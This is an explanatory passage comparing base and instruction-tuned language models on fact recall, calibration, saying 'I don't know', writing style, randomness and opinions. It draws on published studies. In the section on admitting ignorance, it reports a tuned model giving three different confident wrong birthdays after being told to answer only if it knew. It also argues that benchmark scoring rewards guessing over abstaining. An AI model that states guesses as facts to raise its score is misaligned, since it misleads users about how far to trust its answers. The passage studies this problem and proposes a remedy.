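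The tuned model did about as badly in chat, its usual format, as it did with the completion prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt format is not a good explanation either. The change is therefore in the weights. It is still unclear whether the tuned model has lost the figures or only ranks them lower.

Allen-Zhu and Li's design could help settle this. Researchers could fine-tune the tuned model on questions about the areas of half the lakes, then test it on the other half. If its score returned to the base model's level, the areas of the test lakes must still have been in the weights, because the new training data didn't include them. A failure would be less informative, because a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it. The competition's rules excluded fine-tuning, and Khalil and Mourad report no such test outside it. Later in their paper, they say these facts become "extremely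 rare in the output" of the tuned model, which better describes what they measured.

### Facts about whole populations

The instruction tax does not appear on every test of knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models know how traits are distributed in the US population, such as how many people of a given age have ever used marijuana. It took the true figures from ten large datasets, including the census, health surveys and arrest statistics.

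In one prompt, the researchers ask, in effect, whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" labelled A and B. They then look at the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. If A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.03, they divide A's probability by the total and take the model's estimate for "yes" to be 25%. They repeat this with the letters swapped and average the results, because models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. On their scale, 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and 0 means they are no better than a crude baseline, such as giving every option the same probability.

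Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 94 of the harder tasks, which combine two to five characteristics such as age, sex and income. In every family, the tuned model did as well as the base model or better. This included Gemma 3 27B, whose tuned model had done much worse than its base model on areas. The conflicting results must therefore come from differences between the tasks rather than between model families.

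The two studies differ in at least two ways. A lake's area is a single figure that must have appeared in the model's training data, but few pages state the rate of diabetes among people of a particular age, education and income, so a model has to estimate it from scattered evidence. Khalil and Mourad also let the base model continue a list, whereas Plečko and colleagues asked it to choose a lettered option, a format that may suit tuned models better.

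The scores were also very low. With lettered answers, the best of the tuned models in the main comparison averaged 17 out of 100 on the harder tasks. On a subset of those tasks, always giving the population average, regardless of the person's characteristics, would have scored 46, more than any model tested. A score near zero can't fall much further, so this benchmark has little power to detect a tax. It shows that tuning does not damage everything one might call knowledge, but it is weak evidence against Khalil and Mourad's result for areas.

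### Answer frequencies as a measure of confidence

So far a model has either had a fact or lacked it. Often its position is in between, and repeated sampling makes this visible. Suppose someone samples 20 completions of "The total area of Lake Orva is", where the lake and all the figures are invented:

| Answers, in square kilometres | Number of samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 405, 410 (three times), 412 (six times), 420 (twice) | 12 | 60% |
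| 300 (three times), 310 (twice) | 5 | 25% |
| 159 (twice) | 2 | 10% |
| 1,070 | 1 | 5% |

Khalil and Mourad's voting method would return 412, the median of the largest group. The two samples of 159 give the same area in square miles but with the wrong unit attached, so the model may have stored the fact but retrieved it badly. The largest group's 60% share can serve as a measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

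How informative that confidence is depends on the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its main answer is right about 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 60%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration is measured over many questions, so it can't show whether 412 is right for this lake.

The best-known early evidence on calibration comes from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). For multiple-choice questions, they compare the probability the model gave each letter from A to D with how often that letter was correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning.

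Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one token. For an open question, a model may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of either string is a poor measure of its confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration by meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, much as in the lake example. The questions covered trivia and mathematics, and every prompt contained five worked examples.

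Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which get many more questions wrong. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gets only 20% of hard questions right is well calibrated if its confidence on them is 20%.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the pretraining loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's main answer has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Treating everything else as one alternative answer, its average loss is

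$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If it lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would fall to about 0.673, the lowest value possible without better information about which answers are right. Training that minimises the loss should make such a simple adjustment. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes these adjustments, and give partial theoretical support for that assumption.

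The explanation also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. A model that reasons step by step usually can't do this, because its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were in fact underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify.

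Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and usually too confident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss, which continues to push the model towards calibration, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning replace that loss. If a reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the best policy for Lake Orva is to give 412 every time, even if the evidence for it is no better than before. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

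Tuning does not always destroy calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 using three methods of estimating uncertainty. Across model sizes, the tuned versions had lower calibration error, meaning a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The conflict with earlier results may come partly from how confidence was measured. Nakkiran and colleagues counted a model's answers instead of asking how sure it was. A test that uses stated confidence would favour models that have learned to respond to requests. Qwen3's post-training may also have been better for calibration than Mistral's.

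When tuning does make a model overconfident, the overconfidence can be at least partly reversed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small pretrained models to correct the confidence of tuned ones. Using Gemma-3-12B this way reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Saying "I don't know"

Only someone who draws many samples can see the 60% in the lake example. A person who draws one gets a flat statement such as "412 square kilometres" or, one time in four, a figure of 300 or 310 in the same confident style. A remark such as "about 412, but I'm not certain" would help this person in a way that good calibration alone doesn't. Such a remark is a conversational act because it tells a listener how far to trust the speaker.

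Pretraining gives a model little reason to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. A writer who doesn't know a lake's area usually leaves it out, so reference pages contain figures and very few admissions of ignorance. When "I don't know" does appear in a forum or an interview, it means that the person didn't know. A model that predicts such text well will write the phrase where a person would be likely to, whether or not the model has the fact. For example, it may know a minor politician's birthday but still write "I don't know" because almost nobody on a forum could give the date.

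Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model has to get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can only guess. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of items seen once as the chance that the next item will be one not seen before. A calibrated model should therefore leave about 20% of its probability for birthdays it hasn't seen, and since it can't tell which date is right, nearly all of this goes to wrong dates. Their theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

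$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s$ at 0.2, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 0.19. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 0.08, so the theorem is most informative for very large training sets.

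The theory's definition of an error has changed. In an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one (*Innovation*, 2026). The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Mistakes on real web pages would add to the error rate, as would the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li found, in which their model failed on facts it had seen hundreds of times in a single wording.

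A model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, though the model then predicts text somewhat less accurately.

A program around a base model can also indicate that an answer is unknown. Khalil and Mourad's system returns an empty list when no answer recurs often enough across samples. Their "none" examples instead teach the model to recognise questions that have no answer, such as where a living person died. The scoring treats these two kinds of empty result alike, but a user would want to know which was meant. Voting misses some errors because the model sometimes kept naming the same city for someone who was still alive, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. To catch these cases, Khalil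 and Mourad added a separate prompt that asks the model only to complete whether the person is alive or dead, which is much more widely known than where people died.

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, answering 412 for Lake Orva with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

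Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and give one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering 412 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points and the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model scores higher by saying it doesn't know. To benefit from this rule, a model needs a usable estimate of its own confidence. Most of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested already have one in the spread of their answers.

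## Styles of writing and code

There are many correct ways to describe a lake. A travel brochure, a geological survey and a child's diary would each do it differently, and most readers could tell them apart from a sentence or two. Knowing a style means knowing how a kind of text is written, including its typical words, constructions and length. A base model shows that it knows a style when it continues a text in that style.

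Pretraining directly rewards a model for distinguishing styles. After "the lake is", a brochure is more likely than a survey to continue with "breathtaking", so a model that confused the two would predict both badly. But pretraining doesn't reward keeping the same style across documents, so a base model has many styles, and the prompt determines which one appears.

### Scoring register

A register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation or news reporting. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in many kinds of text and found groups of features that tend to occur together. Second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and short words, for example, are all signs of an involved, interactive style. He combined the counts into six dimensions and scored each text on all six. The first dimension runs from involved to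 informational, and the second from narrative to non-narrative.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used these dimensions to test how well 16 models could continue a text in its own style. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared its continuations with the real ones. The base models needed only the text, but the tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, by summarising it or answering questions in it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same manner and style.

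Human authors also drift within a text. On the first dimension, the second parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore scaled each model's error by the variation between the two human parts:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}_d}, \qquad B = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_6^2}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference on dimension $d$ between the real continuation and the model's, and $\mathrm{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. If the average difference is 3 points and the standard error is 0.2, the model's score on that dimension is 15. The total $B$ is zero for a model that matches the human averages. $B$ is useful for ranking models on the same texts, but its absolute value means little because standard errors shrink as a corpus grows.

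The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best total in English. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 did especially well on the third dimension, which separates references that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "yesterday", from references that the text spells out. Nearly all the other models spelled out too much. Davinci-002 still drifted significantly on three other dimensions.

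Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. Later base models, including Llama 3.1, may have trained on text that other language models wrote, so some of their stylistic habits could come from assistants. Good results also depend on enough training text in the language. Neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech.

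One test passage came from a memoir whose author had always said "Hope so!" without much conviction. Llama's continuation kept the memoir's plain, confessional tone. GPT-4.5, a tuned model, wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving".

### Does tuning pull genres together?

If tuning gave a model one preferred style, its news reports, stories and academic papers should become more alike. Milička and colleagues found this for some texts. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on a number of texts, and these all scored about −30 on the first dimension, far towards the informational end, whatever their original register.

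In GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, news and academic texts hardly changed between the completion mode and the chat version, while fiction, already at the opposite end from informational writing, moved further away from it, widening the gap between genres. The comparison is imperfect because the model behind the completion mode had also been trained with reinforcement learning. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a paper by the same researchers describing the generated texts, concludes that base models generally did better but that there is no single "AI language".

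The best evidence that tuning pulls models towards a common style comes from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). It reports a similar continuation test on thousands of American and other English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, using the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The tuned models used present participial clauses ("killing all on board") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times. The base models stayed closer to human rates. Tuning had moved Llama towards a dense, noun-heavy style, even when the text it was continuing was informal speech.

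The two kinds of model also overused different words. The smaller Llama base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document. Such repetition is a common problem in base models and isn't evidence of a preferred vocabulary. The tuned models overused "palpable" and "camaraderie" across many documents and genres, which is much better evidence of the models' own style.

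Base models don't write exactly like people, though. In a study by Reinhart and colleagues, a simple classifier could distinguish text written by Llama base models from human text about 75% of the time, and a more flexible classifier did better by using combinations of features.

Tuning may also reduce variety within a genre. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. Tuned models from the 2025 comparison used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types than base models from 2023, and tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. The older base models used a wider range of word types than the journalists. But the newer models also had different pretraining and received explicit instructions, so the comparison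 doesn't show how much of the narrowing tuning caused.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Knowing a kind of text includes knowing how much its examples vary. A random number is the simplest case, because only the spread of the answers matters. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of it. One was Meta's own, and the other three came from different stages of Tülu, an openly documented training recipe.

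The base models came much closer than the tuned models to giving each number equally often. The tuned models gave 7 far too often, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. People asked for a random number also favour 7, and it was the base models' most common answer too, so tuning seems to have strengthened a bias from pretraining. Raising the temperature mostly moved probability to invalid answers and did not fix the bias.

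When asked for ten numbers in a row from 0 to 10, some of the larger tuned models produced each number about equally often, but did so by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats (11!/11¹⁰). Sequences from every tuned model most often had no repeats, while those from the base models most often had three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

Predictability is a disadvantage in a game against someone who can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

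| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |

Instruction tuning alone did the least damage in both games. It also damaged calibration less than preference optimisation did in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. The base model's play was still some way from random.

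In a test closer to ordinary writing, West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the base model and two tuned ones, all with 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics. On every topic, the base model wrote the poem people judged most original. It never wrote the one they judged most pleasant, and it wrote their overall favorite on only one topic. Meta's tuned model began all five of its poems about sleep with the word "Softly", while one of the base model's began "Sleep is a temporary death."

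Sixty poems are a small sample, and a contest rewards the best poem rather than the typical one. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Across the contests, preference correlated positively with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on people's preferences could therefore favour pleasant poems over unusual ones, which would explain the results even if the model lost no poetic knowledge.

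### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may be able to state how often each answer should occur without producing the answers at those rates. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) by giving models a target distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In one condition, they asked for a single draw and repeated the request 200 times. In the other, they asked for the whole distribution at once, as probabilities or as a list of examples.

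They measured the error as total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

$P(x)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the share in the target distribution. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answers in common. It equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the target. A model that always gives A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

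Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 when it produced one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. The prompt stated the target, so the model could mostly copy it in its description. Another test used 100 survey questions without giving the real results in the prompt. GPT-4o's descriptions of how the American public answered had an average distance of 0.22 from those results. When it instead answered once in the role of each of 100 people, the distance was 0.46. So the model had some knowledge of the spread that its individual answers didn't reflect.

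Jang and colleagues tested whether tuning was responsible by comparing base and tuned versions of three model families. The tuned version was worse on average in each family, although the tuned Llama 3.1 8B did better than its base at the 70/30 target. The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on the two more complicated targets.

A further experiment changed only the weights. The difference between the tuned and base weights is the tuning update, and one can add any fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

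$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the released tuned model. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same prompt throughout, with three worked examples, and sampled 200 answers for each of five targets at temperature 1.

| Share of the tuning update added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
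|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Average probability of the most likely answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

The distance rises from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 for the released model. Going a quarter further than the developers did raises it to 0.519. A program that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these five targets. The released model also scored 0.54 when Jang and colleagues used its chat template instead of the worked examples.

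More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base on trillions more tokens but without the instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in the same comparison. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

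Whether this narrowing is a loss depends on the task. Khalil and Mourad's voting system needed only the most common answer for the area of a lake, and a user who asks for the area once would usually want that answer too. But someone who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ.

### Completing code and asking for it

Code has styles in the same sense as prose, but with the advantage that one can run it to see whether it works. It also shows clearly how the kind of document affects the quality of what a base model writes. Suppose the prompt is the start of a Python function, with its name and a comment on what it should do:

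```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the number of vowels in text, ignoring case."""
```

This is an unfinished document, and nearly every file that begins this way goes on to the body of the function. A capable base model might write:

```python
    return sum(letter in "aeiou" for letter in text.lower())
```

It may then start a second function that counts consonants, since a file with one such function often has others.

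Now suppose the prompt is "Write me a function that counts the vowels in a string." People write sentences like this on forums, so the model might continue with the rest of the post: "It should ignore case. This is what I have so far, but it gives 5 for 'hello'." The poster's code would come next:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    count = 0
    for letter in text.lower():
        if letter == "a" or "e" or "i" or "o" or "u":
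            count += 1
    return count
```

Both completions are invented, but the bug is common among beginners. Python treats the bare "e" in the condition as true, so the function counts every letter, and the poster gets 5 for "Hello" instead of 2.

The broken function is an excellent prediction. People post code on forums because it doesn't work, and this code produces exactly the wrong result that the post describes. Getting that right requires a fairly good understanding of the function. But the code doesn't correctly answer the request, like the textbook mistakes that Chan and colleagues discuss. The problem is easy to miss with code because the output contains a complete function and looks like an attempt to help. The thread might continue with a correct reply, but a program that tested only the first function would mark it wrong.

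Changing the request into a document can avoid this. If the same sentence is a comment at the top of a file, followed by "def count_vowels(", the model is unlikely to continue with a forum post.

Coding benchmarks for base models use the same approach. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, gives the model the opening line and description of each function, then tests the model's continuation up to the end of the function. Tuned models often get the problem in a chat message that asks for the complete function, and the test program then has to extract the code from the surrounding explanations. A difference between base and tuned scores can therefore come from the weights, the prompt or the extraction method. Running both models on both kinds of prompt would help separate these, as it did for lake areas.

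### Having a style and choosing one

In the continuation tests, the first 500 words established the style. A person who asks for a text usually describes a situation instead of supplying a sample, and the writer has to work out what kind of language suits that situation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue that continuing a long sample mainly tests what a model learned in pretraining. They wanted to know whether models could infer the register from a description.

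The researchers gave seven tuned models descriptions of real texts in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. A story prompt, for example, described an online writing forum and gave an idea a member had posted. They compared 600 generated texts in each register with human ones, using Biber's features. Every model's texts differed from human texts by much more than human samples differed from each other. Conversation was generally the hardest register, and all the models made it too informational. Giving the models up to three human examples usually made little difference, and larger models were not consistently better.

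Nieth and colleagues left out base models because they tend not to follow instructions. As a result, the evidence that base models have many styles comes from prompts that set the style, while the evidence on how models choose a style themselves comes only from tuned models. A fairer test would present each description as the opening of a document. For example, a request for a conversation between two sisters could become the heading of a transcript, with their names, ages and the place of the recording. West and Potts made a similar adjustment because their base models often needed the task as context rather than as a command.

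A base model that can match its style to a heading is choosing what usually follows that heading, which may not be what the reader needs. Given the heading of a medical journal article, it would write technical prose even if the person who typed the heading were a patient hoping for a plain explanation. To suit its style to that person, a model needs some idea of what they want. Tuned models get practice at this, but their training also rewards styles that please most raters.

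A large early comparison suggests that examples in the prompt only partly close the gap between a base model and one trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The raters judged whole responses, so the remaining gap includes accuracy and relevance as well as style.

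## Opinions

A base model can write a newspaper column in favour of banning cars from city centres and, on the next run, one against it. To write either, it has to know what people think about cars and why, but it doesn't need an opinion of its own.

### What it means to hold an opinion

A stance is the side that an answer takes on a question. A model holds an opinion if it takes a stance and keeps it when someone rewords the question, reorders the answer options, or changes the implied speaker, meaning the person whose words the text appears to be. The table gives invented probabilities that four models answer "yes" when asked whether cities should ban cars from their centres.

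| Version of the question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, "yes" listed first | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| New wording, "yes" listed first | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Original wording, "no" listed first | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Reader survey in a cycling newsletter, "yes" first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Reader survey in a motoring magazine, "yes" first | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

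Only Model D holds an opinion. Model A picks whichever option comes first, and Model B answers as a typical reader of each publication would. Model C is perfectly stable but takes no side, because half of its answers are "yes" and half are "no". A model with a neutral opinion would instead say every time that, for instance, a ban makes sense only in cities with good public transport.

Knowing what opinions people hold is different from having opinions. A pollster may know how a country divides over the death penalty without having a view on it. In the survey test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o described the spread of American opinion much better than it reproduced that spread in individual answers. As with styles, pretraining rewards knowing the range of opinions but does not reward keeping the same view from one document to the next.

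### The argument that base models have none

The case against base models having opinions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An opinion must be stable under changes that are irrelevant to the question.
2. A base model's stance follows the implied author of the text or the layout of the question.
3. A base model therefore reports opinions without holding any.

A strict demand for stability would also rule out many human opinions. Survey researchers have long known that the order of the options affects people's answers. People also give conflicting answers to related questions about euthanasia, but few would conclude that these people have no opinion on it. It is more reasonable to treat stability as a matter of degree and compare a model's stability with that of people.

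It is also debatable whether a change of speaker is irrelevant. A speechwriter who argues for a policy at work and votes against it still has an opinion, which one can learn by asking outside working hours. A base model can't be asked outside a role, because every prompt suggests some kind of document and an author for it. One could object that the test is therefore unfair to base models. A defender of the argument would reply that the test correctly shows that a base model has no view apart from those of the authors it predicts. In a tuned model, the chat template fixes one speaker, the assistant, although that speaker's opinions may only be traits of a character that the model simulates.

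A base model can also be stable without having an opinion. Its answers average over the likely authors of a text, just as they do over kinds of document. If 60% of the likely authors support a car ban, the model will support it in about 60% of samples, and this figure may hardly change when someone rewords the question or swaps the options. Similarly, an electorate may favour a policy by 60% to 40% for years without any voter being 60% in favour. Only changing the implied author would show that the model's figure depends on who seems to be writing.

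### Choosing the first option

The clearest evidence that layout can determine a base model's answers comes from a check that Liu, Xu and colleagues ran before training their models (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026). Their questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, religion, privacy and family life. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took these from Pew Research surveys of Americans (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023).

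Liu and colleagues kept only questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion, each with two to five numbered options. The researchers gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and counted the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer. All three models chose option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. A model choosing evenly among the options would have picked it 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the number of options.

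Liu and colleagues didn't treat these answers as preferences, because nobody had trained the base models to answer with an option number, and they left the base models out of their analysis of values. That seems right. The result fits Model A in the table, but it doesn't show that the content of the options had no effect. Suppose a model gives option 1 a probability of 0.70 when "yes" comes first and 0.60 when "no" comes first. It picks option 1 both times, but the probability of "yes" is 0.70 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The average is 0.55, a slight lean towards "yes" that is lost if only the top answer is counted. Plečko and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of population statistics by swapping the labels and averaging.

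The first option was also always numbered 1, so the models may have favoured the digit rather than the position. In either case, one can't learn a base model's opinions by asking a numbered question and recording the model's top answer.

### Tests of political orientation

Base models can also answer in words. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass Test, to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Each model took each test ten times. A program put each item between an introduction and a closing request, chosen at random from a prepared set to discourage a fixed pattern of answers. GPT-3.5 then matched each response to one of the test's permitted answers or marked it invalid.

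Most of the tests placed most of the chat models left of centre. The base models did not show this pattern, but Rozado calls their results inconclusive because the models often failed to answer coherently.

| | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of invalid responses | 11% | 42% |
| Agreement between GPT-3.5 and Rozado on which answer a response gave | 93% | 56% |
| Typical variation in a model's score between retakes | 6.7% | 18.3% |

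When chat models such as GPT-4 gave invalid responses, they often declined to answer, saying they had no political preferences. Base models tended to write something that contained none of the permitted answers, and the share of their responses that were invalid rose to 60% when Rozado dropped the closing request and changed some settings.

Someone who answered at random would also score near the middle on many such tests, because left-wing and right-wing answers would roughly cancel out. The low agreement on the base models' answers adds similar noise. These tests therefore can't show whether the base models lack a left-wing lean because they reflect a balanced mix of authors or because their answers had little to do with the questions.

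### Leaning towards poorer and less educated groups

Santurkar and colleagues found something more specific than a missing lean. They gave the OpinionQA questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of which they classed as base models, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for how well a model matches a group is

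$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W(q)}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $N_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, not counting refusal. $W(q)$ is the least amount of probability that one has to move to turn the model's answers into the group's, multiplied by the number of places it moves. Moving 10% of the answers from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" therefore costs half as much as moving them to "not too much". A score of 1 is a perfect match.

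The opinions of all four base models most closely matched those of poorer and less educated people. OpenAI's later tuned models tended to match the opinions of richer and more educated people. The table compares davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-003, a tuned model.

| Model and order of options | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more | Did not finish high school | Postgraduate |
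|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, survey order | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.775 |
| davinci, shuffled | 0.811 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| text-davinci-003, survey order | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 0.716 |
| text-davinci-003, shuffled | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.664 | 0.703 |

The shuffled rows come from a test of whether the order of the options affected the results. Davinci's gap between the income groups was 0.024 with the options in Pew's order and 0.021 with them shuffled, so a tendency to choose the first option doesn't explain why it matched poorer people better. Santurkar and colleagues also tried adding a neutral instruction or a formatting example before the question, and report that the ranking of the groups stayed largely the same.

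These checks don't rule out another explanation, that the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. For example, on a question with four options, one group might split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. It appears closer to the first group's views only because that group is more evenly divided. Shuffling the options doesn't change such a model's probabilities.

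Three details in the results fit this explanation:

- The smallest base model, ada, matched the public better than davinci did, although it had 350 million parameters to davinci's 175 billion. It is unlikely that ada knew more about American opinion.
- The base models gave the "refused" option between 13% and 21% of their probability, while 1.5% of people refused. An even spread over four answers and a refusal would give it 20%.
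- For some models, the answer letters together received only about 30% of the total probability. The scores ignore the rest.

None of this proves that the lean is an artefact. To find out, one could score a model that always spreads its probability evenly across the options and see whether it ranks the groups in the same order. Santurkar and colleagues did use a random baseline, but it picked a single option for each question instead of spreading its probability. They suggest instead that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar groups of writers on the internet. That could be true, though it isn't obvious that people who write on the internet are poorer and less educated than other Americans.

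Even if the lean is real, it doesn't show that the models hold opinions. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "LM opinions" only for brevity, and that the models reflect the opinions of people.

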